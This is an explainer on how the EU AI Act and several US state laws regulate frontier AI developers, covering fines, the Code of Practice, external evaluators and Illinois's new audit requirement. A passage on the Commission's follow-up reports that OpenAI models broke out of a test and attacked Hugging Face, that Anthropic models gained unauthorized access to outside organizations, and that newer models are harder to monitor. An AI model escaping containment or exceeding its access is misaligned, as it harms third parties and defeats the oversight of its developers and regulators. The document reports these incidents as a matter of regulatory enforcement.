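Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the act's rules on models, fails to answer a request for information properly, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine for each is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The official text sets no lower maximum for withholding information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1%.

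A provider with €20 billion in annual turnover can be fined at most €600 million, which is 3% of its turnover. The table compares this with the maximum penalties for a company of the same size under the two state laws, ignoring exchange rates.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
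| Company with 20 billion in revenue | €600 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Share of that revenue | 3% | 0.005% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| Who imposes it | The Commission, subject to court review | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| Penalty for refusing to let the state test a model | Same maximum | None, as the state has no power to test | None, as the state has no power to test |

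A company would have to commit 600 violations of California's SB 53, or 201 of New York's RAISE Act, to owe as much, even if each violation drew the highest penalty.

The €15 million alternative matters only for providers with turnover below €500 million, for whom it exceeds 3% of turnover. A laboratory with €50 million in turnover could in principle be fined 30% of it, while the million-dollar penalties in the two state laws would not apply to a company that small.

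The comparison somewhat exaggerates the practical difference. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider the violation's seriousness and duration, so few fines are likely to approach the maximum. The state figures also leave out what a company might owe under other laws, as in the public nuisance claim in California's suit against OpenAI. Even so, $1 million is trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue, while €600 million would be enough to concern its board. A withdrawal order could cost the company more than any fine, since it would lose its European sales of the model.

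Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes. The company can see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts redacted. A small number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see unredacted documents in the case file, but not the Commission's internal papers. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

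The Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

It is unclear whether the Commission can impose "periodic penalty payments", the EU law term for sums that build up until a company complies. Article 101 and the procedural rules both refer to them, but the clause that creates the Commission's power to punish providers mentions only fines. Without this power, a very rich company could calculate that it would lose less by paying a single fine than by revealing what the Commission wants to see.

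### What signing the Code of Practice does

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a provider can meet its duties under the act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Christoph, and Meta is the most prominent provider that has not. Refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from any of the duties.

The main benefit of signing the Code is that it gives a provider a recognized way to demonstrate compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, with less certainty about what the AI Office will accept. The Commission has said in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories. Other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

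The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but Article 101 doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower it. A company that made a serious effort to keep its commitments would presumably pay less. One that signed the Code and then ignored it might not, because after signing it would be harder for the company to claim that it had misunderstood the requirements.

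The Office can still request information from a company that signs the Code, evaluate its models and propose a fine, and Article 89 expressly lets it monitor whether signatories keep their promises. Signing also doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the act. The act gives that presumption only to companies that follow harmonized standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

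To fine a company that breaks a commitment in the Code, the Commission would have to show that the company had also breached the act itself, for example by failing to mitigate a systemic risk, because Article 101 does not list breaking the Code as a ground for a fine. SB 53 is stricter in this one respect, since a large developer violates the law by breaching its own framework. A Californian prosecutor could therefore have an easier case to prove than the Commission, though the penalty would be far smaller.

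### The first four months

Before August, the AI Office depended on providers' cooperation. The EU sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. During that year the Office held "technical compliance dialogues", meetings where its staff and providers discussed the providers' risk assessments and safeguards.

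The AI Office still prefers dialogue with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which talking is not enough. There is a good argument for this, since methods for measuring systemic risk are immature and engineers may explain a problem more frankly in a meeting than in a letter that lawyers have checked for liability. But outsiders can't see what the companies agreed to change, or whether the Office accepted weak answers.

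The first formal requests came on August 24, three weeks after the powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" and risks a fine only for a false or misleading answer. Article 101 has no such exception, so a provider that doesn't answer could be fined.

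More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission confirmed the number on September 1 but did not name the recipients. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Some providers received no request. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

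The Commission then turned to the summer's security incidents. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarizes in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. This followed the Office's announced procedure of starting with dialogue and making a formal request if dialogue falls short.

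By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of December 6, the Commission had not announced any fines, corrective measures, Article 92 evaluations or formal proceedings under these rules.

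Some lawyers doubt that the act covers either company's incident, because both happened during testing. The act exempts research activities, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research before placing them on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts reject that view, the Office's powers would be weakest during development, when a company knows least about what a new model can do.

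### Strong on paper?

Christoph, writing before the powers took effect, called them among the most far-reaching that any government had claimed over frontier AI, but doubted that the Office had the resources to use them. Agence Europe put the Office's staff at 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. Those 40 have to read submissions from dozens of providers, run the dialogues, and be ready to test models from some of the world's richest companies. Christoph cites a report by the nonprofit Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

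The evidence so far also comes largely from the companies. A company answers a request for information with its own account and faces a penalty for lying. In November, Pour Demain and two other nonprofits sent an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. In the letter, which Uuk describes, they wrote that the act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and urged the Commission to use its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

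Pressure from Washington might also make the Commission hesitate to withdraw an American company's leading model. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a law other than the AI Act. A similar response to a withdrawal could hurt European exporters who have nothing to do with AI. An independent agency would be somewhat better insulated from this pressure.

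In the Commission's defense, four months is a short time. The Commission sent its first requests within three weeks and followed up when the answers about specific incidents were inadequate. Forty safety staff is few for the task, but New York had announced only one full-time employee for its office, and California created no dedicated supervisor under SB 53. The Commission can also hire outside experts, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

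Early enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, is somewhat encouraging. The Act's main duties for these platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they still made platforms take compliance more seriously by showing that the Commission would use its powers. He also notes that the team behind those cases had more staff and years of experience with competition law, so the AI Office may find it harder to achieve the same effect.

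There is more reason to doubt the Office's technical ability than its willingness to act. Sending questions to 30 companies takes lawyers and a list of topics, but evaluating a frontier model takes people who can design a test the developer did not think of, and secure computers for handling the results. The Office could find out whether it has these people and computers without accusing anyone of a violation, because Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model simply to investigate systemic risk.

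## How much does the EU rely on outside evaluators?

The AI Office can get some of the technical skill it lacks from outsiders. The Commission may appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf, and it has hired contractors to build tests. The Code of Practice also commits its signatories to having outside evaluators test their most capable models before release. This adds something close to a third-party audit to the EU's direct supervision, although companies can decline to sign the Code, and signatories can use two broad exceptions to this commitment.

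### Experts the Commission appoints

Under its procedural rules of July 2026, the European Commission can publish a call for experts and keep a standing list of suitable people. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the work through the EU's ordinary procurement procedures. The company under examination can object to the choice but has no other say in it.

An expert must be independent of every AI provider, including those the Commission is not examining. The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. These connections count against an expert but do not automatically disqualify the expert. The Commission can end an appointment if a later change casts serious doubt on the expert's independence.

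The experts answer to the Commission and must keep what they learn confidential. The rules on appointing them do not require the company to pay a fee, so the EU presumably pays them from its own budget.

The scientific panel is the most obvious source of experts. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and most work in universities, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their term. Three of the 60 members (Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung) also helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. These three know the chapter very well, but they may be slower than other experts to notice its flaws.

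### The evaluation contracts

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for technical help with monitoring models. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, listed the estimated value of each of the six contracts:

| Subject | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
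| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Broader social risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing models that act as agents | €1.08 million |

These add up to €9.08 million, though a copy of the notice on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro (2025) gives €9.33 million. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

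FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The work will last three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), which does not give the final price. The group includes SecureBio, which assesses biological threats and already had a similar contract with the US government (SecureBio, 2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group, which had helped the AI Office prepare the Code, won the contract on social risks.

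Besides running tests, the contractors will help the AI Office develop risk scenarios and the thresholds that go with them, according to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The act sets no such thresholds, so this advice could influence what the Office considers adequate. The contractors will also build tests that only the Commission can see, so companies can't train their models to pass them. On request, they will attack models to find weaknesses and run "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

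If all six contracts last three years, their estimated value is about €3 million a year, including €600,000 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That would pay for a few specialists, but probably not for repeated large studies of every new frontier model.

The Commission may eventually send evaluators into AI companies. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office has asked for expert advice on "embedded evaluations". According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside AI laboratories. Lena argues that access is necessary but not enough, because companies still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would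 make them visible without dictating them.

### Evaluators hired under the Code

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but the act does not require outsiders to take part. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing only "as appropriate". But the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model for systemic risks before it goes on the market. These risks always include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

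Evaluators must receive adequate access, information, computing power and time. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The company may not store or analyze the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. These terms are much more specific than those in SB 1047, which would have entitled auditors only to "materials".

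The hypothetical company with the 12-point gap would therefore have needed outside evaluators to test its model for biological risks before release. They might have confirmed the result or found a much larger gap with the safeguards off. Either way, the company itself would have decided whether to release the model, but it would have had to tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' findings affected that decision.

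The company sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the day of release, with only the redactions that national security laws require. The report includes any available reports from the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and explains why the company chose those evaluators. It also contains at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant test, so the Office can see directly how the model responded. The company publishes at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

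The chapter's qualification requirements cover expertise, information security and confidentiality, but don't limit how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer. In 2026 the European Commission's AI Office invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of evaluators that companies hire. It has since published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

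The Code requires much less outside checking of a company's conduct. Signatories must assess at least once a year whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, but they can do this themselves. They need external assurance about their risk management only "as appropriate". Most American audit proposals, by contrast, emphasize compliance over testing.

### The two exceptions

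A company does not need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must:

- score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- raise no materially different risk scenarios;
- have no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, published by FAR.AI, the speaker calls this clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model at once. If the company can show that the largest is safe, it may be able to rely on that finding for a smaller one with similar safeguards.

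This exception seems sensible for smaller versions of a well-tested model. But the reference model does not need to have been externally evaluated itself. It can be a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception is of little use for a new flagship model, because flagships are normally more capable than their predecessors.

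The second exception applies if the company searches early and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the missing evaluation in its Model Report. With a 20-point limit, the invented company might still be able to accept a 12-point gap but not an 18-point one.

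The Code does not require the company to offer a reasonable fee or to delay the release until an evaluator is available. A company that offered unattractive terms could therefore find no evaluator and still claim to have complied. The AI Office could reject that claim, but it would first have to find out what the company had offered.

### What changed between drafts

The first draft, from November 2024, had a broader requirement. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes it as requiring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and reports that it named the AI Office as one possible tester. The final text does not name the Office as a tester, so the company alone must arrange testing.

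In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 16 commitments for the most capable models. The final version has ten such commitments. None of the ten is specifically about external evaluation, which is covered in an appendix on testing methods.

The chairs who led the drafting mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but did not connect these to the evaluation clause. One legal constraint is fairly clear, since the Code explains how to comply with the act, which doesn't make outside testing compulsory. A shortage of evaluators would also explain the second exception.

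### Access after release

The Code also protects researchers who examine a model once it is on the market. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory must also publish its criteria for selecting evaluators.

The company may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, as long as they follow rules such as not misusing users' data. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These protections resemble the safe harbor that California's experts discussed in 2025 and that legislators left out of SB 53. However, they cover only evaluators the company selects, so researchers it rejects are not protected.

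### Who signed

The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to extracts from the Commission's list on the website AI for Less Suffering. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter matters only to providers of the most advanced models, so signing it has little practical effect for a company without such a model. The chairs assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter.

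Meta has not signed, so it has not promised to use external evaluators. The AI Office can still ask why Meta's own tests are enough. Non-signatories face heavier questioning, which Christoph sees as an incentive for Meta to sign. But if Meta could show that its internal testing was equally rigorous, the Commission would find it hard to fine the company just for not hiring an external evaluator.

### Why notified bodies don't certify models

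The AI Act uses private certifiers, called notified bodies, for some products. Member states authorize these organizations to check products against EU law before companies sell them. A company that makes a biometric system, such as facial recognition, needs a notified body's certificate unless it has fully applied recognized standards. Products such as medical devices go through the checks that their own laws already require. For most other high-risk systems, including software that ranks job applicants, the company assesses itself.

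Recital 125 restricts outside certification "at least in an initial phase", citing certifiers' current experience in product safety and the different nature of the risks.

The recitals do not explain why general-purpose models have no such certification, but the drafting history suggests a partial answer. The Commission's 2021 proposal was a product safety law without specific rules for these models. Parliament and the member states added them during later negotiations, in a separate chapter with its own supervisor. Parliament's 2023 version mentioned involving independent experts in evaluating "foundation models", an earlier term for much the same technology, but did not assign the work to notified bodies.

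There are also practical reasons, though legislators may not have had them in mind. A certifier usually checks a product with a stated purpose against a detailed standard, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and the science of testing it is immature. If certifiers lacked the experience to assess recruitment software, they were even less ready to assess a frontier model. Certification has been slow to develop even for ordinary AI products. Christoph notes that the Commission tied its proposed delay of the rules for high-risk systems to the readiness of standards and the arrangements for checking compliance.

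### Appointed by the regulator or hired by the company

| | Expert appointed by the Commission | Evaluator hired under the Code | Notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The Commission | The company | The company, from an authorized list |
| Who pays | Presumably the EU budget | Presumably the company | The company |
| Who sees the findings | The Commission, and the company if the Commission uses them against it | The company and the AI Office | The company, while authorities learn of certificates granted or refused |
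| Can it block a sale? | No, but the Commission can act on its findings | No | Yes, by refusing a certificate |

An expert appointed by the Commission has no reason to please the company. But the Commission will probably send one only after a problem has appeared or the company's answers have proved inadequate, and by then the model may have millions of users. An evaluator hired by the company works before release, when a bad result can still change the decision to release the model, but may hope for another contract. The Code reduces this conflict of interest by letting the AI Office see the evaluator's report and the company's reasons for choosing that evaluator. The Office could then appoint its own expert to repeat a doubtful test.

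That safeguard depends on finding an expert who hasn't recently worked for a developer. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. If a laboratory tests a model for OpenAI in March, that contract counts against it when the Commission looks for an independent expert in September. The more outside testing companies buy under the Code, the fewer experts the Commission can appoint without a conflict of interest.

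## Why did Illinois require audits after California and New York dropped them?

Illinois legislators copied most of their disclosure rules from California and New York, then added a yearly audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will both have to pay for audits, supported it. The bill probably also passed more easily because the audits start late and mostly check whether a company has kept its own promises.

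### Who the auditor is and when the work starts

The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. That status depends on the previous calendar year's revenue. If a company that trains frontier models first earned more than $500 million in 2028, it would become a large developer on January 1, 2029, and would have to hire auditors starting April 1. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so even the largest companies' first reports might not appear until 2029.

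The company chooses and pays the auditor, and no state body approves auditors in advance. In the first committee hearing, Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from doing the job, according to the newspaper group CNHI. Legislators responded by requiring "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists.

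The act's independence rules do little more than ban financial interests between the auditor and the company, and payment tied to the audit's result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear, for example, whether an accounting firm that earns $20 million a year from the same company for tax advice would have one. The act also allows an auditor's staff to take jobs with the company as soon as the audit ends, and a company to keep the same auditor indefinitely.

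### What the auditor can see and must report

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which repeats SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, misleading statements and redactions.

The audit doesn't cover Section 15, which contains the incident reporting rules, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the company told the state about every critical safety incident. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the audit as covering the act's obligations generally, which is broader than the text. Leaving incident reporting out of the audit may have been a drafting mistake. Elsewhere, the act lets companies comply by following a designated federal standard, but only if that standard requires audits of risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least as strict as the act's own. Legislators apparently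 thought their audit covered both.

The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. But it can make the auditor read them on its premises, restrict copying and note-taking, and impose confidentiality rules. These precautions make sense for documents about testing models for biological weapons risks, though an auditor who can't take notes may struggle to write a detailed report or defend it a year later.

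The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* says the law enables independent inspections of AI systems. But the act refers only to "materials", as SB 1047 did, and doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to test a model or interview staff. An auditor could argue that some such access is reasonably necessary, and the company could reply that documents are enough.

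The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority;
- the people who took part, their conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
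- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The methods section of an audit report could be more useful to outsiders than the verdict. A finding of substantial compliance is much stronger evidence if the auditor traced a sample of safety decisions back to the original test records than if the auditor spent two days reading policies.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

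The act gives the state no right to see the full audit report. The state can request access only to the report "with redactions", which the company must publish anyway. Yet the act also exempts any unredacted audit reports the state holds from public-records requests. Legislators must have expected the state to obtain some of them, perhaps by subpoena or because a company volunteered one.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping an audit is itself a violation. If the state treated each missed audit as one violation, a company that skipped three would owe at most $7 million. Companies do not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but an auditor's finding that a company broke its own framework would give the Attorney General evidence of another violation.

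### The audit clauses of SB 315 and SB 1047

SB 315's audit clause resembles the one in the final text of SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2028 |
| Who needs an audit | Developers of models with over $100 million in training compute | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| What the auditor checks | The main safety duties, including reasonable care and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | The framework, disclosures, and truth of public statements |
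| Rules for auditors | Best practices, and state regulations from 2027 | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
| Independence | Left to state regulations | No financial interest on either side, and no payment tied to the result |
| Access | Unredacted materials | Unredacted materials, under security rules the company sets |
| Publication | Redacted report, with no deadline | Redacted report and summary within 30 days |
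| State access to the full report | Attorney General, on request | No right under the act |
| Penalty for skipping the audit | Only if this caused harm or an imminent threat, though a court could order compliance | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Penalties for auditors | Up to $10 million in total | None under the act |

SB 315 is stricter than SB 1047 about missed audits and late publication, and it includes basic independence rules that SB 1047 left to regulators. But SB 1047 would have given the state more control over auditors. The Illinois Attorney General would have to use another law, such as one against fraud, to punish an auditor who signed a false report.

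Illinois legislators also didn't give any agency the power to write regulations for audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the emergency management agency could publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. Without guidance, auditors and their clients will largely decide what counts as adequate.

### Is it enough to check a company against its own plan?

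People who want stronger regulation most often object that the company writes the plan it is audited against. Even the NYU Stern Center, which supports the law, calls the audit "relatively modest" because it does not evaluate the model's capabilities or whether the safeguards are adequate. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes auditors as examining model risks and mitigations, but the act requires them only to assess compliance.

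The NYU center cites a company's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" as an example of wording too vague to audit. The statement would hold whether or not the company consulted anyone. SB 315 does little to prevent such wording. It requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, the same verb as in SB 53, but doesn't require commitments specific enough to audit. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required the auditor to consider whether the company's protocol was clear enough to support conclusions about its safety practices. Under SB 315, an auditor could recommend clearer wording, but a vague framework might still pass.

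The main reply to this criticism is that false and broken promises are a real problem, and outsiders often can't detect them. For example, when the Midas Project complained about OpenAI's missing risk tiers, an auditor could have asked for the records and probably found out quickly whether OpenAI had ever assigned the tiers.

An auditor could also compare the confidential summaries of internal-use risk with the full assessments, which the state has no routine way to do, and check redactions against the original documents.

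The ban on misleading statements extends the audit somewhat beyond the framework. Suppose a company announced that its model gave "no meaningful help" with biological weapons, although its own tests had found that novices did twice as well with the model as without it. Even if the company had followed a lax framework perfectly, the auditor should still report the announcement as a deviation from Section 10.

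If the company disclosed the same result accurately, it could still receive a clean audit, provided that its framework allowed the release.

TechNet, a technology industry group, made almost the opposite criticism. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a Senate committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. This is partly right, since "substantially complied", "misleading" and "necessary" all require judgment. However, accountants make comparable judgments when they decide whether an error in a company's accounts is large enough to matter, and most of the Illinois checklist is more factual. An auditor can establish from records whether a company reviewed its framework that year or ran the tests it promised. TechNet's objection would have been stronger against SB 1047, which would have imposed a duty of reasonable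 care.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that the law was a positive development but a low baseline. He worried that modest standards could become the long-term norm. His concern seems reasonable, because a company with a clean audit will have a good argument against further checks.

### How the bill passed

The bill's sponsors presented it on May 13, 2026, as part of a package of eight AI bills. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27.

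Legislators amended the bill between the first hearing and the Senate vote. According to CNHI, the changes drew on requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation. The amendments clarified who could conduct an audit and what it should cover, added protections for confidential information, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. They also added a registration requirement and fees similar to New York's. Curran, who had made the complaint about his neighbor, became a co-sponsor.

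The audit remained the main point of dispute. The NYU center lists the technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents. In written testimony the day before the House vote, NetChoice (2026) called the audit "an impossible compliance burden", arguing that there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for the work. It also complained that terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" were vague, though that phrase does not appear in the text that passed.

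A working group of Illinois legislators looked into whether any firms could do the audits, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026). Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said the group found a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, as well as large accounting firms with the necessary skills, so he was comfortable keeping the requirement.

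Firms that test models or audit companies already exist, but none has yet conducted an audit under the Illinois law, and "generally accepted auditing standards" for frontier safety hardly exist. The delay to 2028 gives the field "roughly a year and a half" from the law's passage to prepare, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The first audits will probably vary a good deal in quality.

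Jeremy Kudon, who heads the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, objected that audits would be expensive for startups with few or no lawyers. The act requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Kudon replied that this was "not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, and that the act might also cover companies that adapt other developers' models. His second argument has some basis, because the act's definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for the original training as well as for later changes. But a small company covered this way would have only the lighter duties, which don't include an audit.

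Kudon also argued that the audit requirement broke an understanding that California, New York and Illinois would all follow the same framework in the first year. New York's RAISE Act had probably lost several of its stronger provisions because Hochul wanted to match California. The same argument for consistency between states failed in Illinois, perhaps because the largest companies did not raise it.

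### Why OpenAI and Anthropic agreed

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. Anthropic said the bill turned practices that leading laboratories already followed voluntarily into a baseline for every leading developer, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). A company that already publishes a framework stands to gain from such a law because its competitors will have to bear similar costs.

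OpenAI called the bill an example of "reverse federalism", in which states lead the way toward a national framework. It published its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the House voted. The Midas Project later complained that the framework was missing tiers.

OpenAI had recently supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected AI developers from liability for extreme events. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who called the bill's safety requirement "very weak" and said companies would get "near total protection" in exchange. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. SB 315 contains no such protection, but it also doesn't let private citizens sue over violations. OpenAI might have been willing to accept an audit requirement if it could help shape a national standard, but this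 is a guess about its motives.

### What differed from New York

The NYU center says Illinois "held firm", and it blames heavy influence from industry for the loss of New York's audit. This may be right, although New York's bill history doesn't record why the audit was deleted. The two proposals also differed in ways that made the Illinois audit easier to accept.

Illinois legislators gave companies about 18 months after the law was signed to find an auditor, compared with 90 days in New York's bill. They also didn't ask auditors to check compliance with a ban on dangerous deployments.

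When New York legislators dropped their audit requirement in the spring of 2025, no state had a frontier AI law. By the time Illinois voted a year later, California already required large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, so Illinois was adding a check on documents that existed. Evidence of danger had also grown. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, testified in Illinois that three leading companies had reported that their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The attack on Hugging Face played no part in the votes, because it happened afterward, in July.

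On the evening of the House vote, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said he looked forward to signing the bill. At the signing, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. New York Governor Kathy Hochul, by contrast, had insisted on a rewrite of her state's bill, though the audit requirement had already been removed by then.

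The law firm Akerman suggests that SB 315's design made it easier to pass. Disclosure and audits are familiar methods, and they rely on private experts rather than on a state government that may have few of its own. By not creating a new agency, Illinois avoided an argument that had troubled SB 1047, but it also left no public body to routinely check the auditors' work.

### California's two laws for auditors

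California took up audits again on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. The bills regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire them.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and models. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements and selection criteria for these organizations and develop procedures for suspending or removing them. The criteria must consider an organization's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence. An organization may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

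The enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly does not require any developer to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit. GovBuddy's summary still describes a new state commission from an earlier version of the bill.

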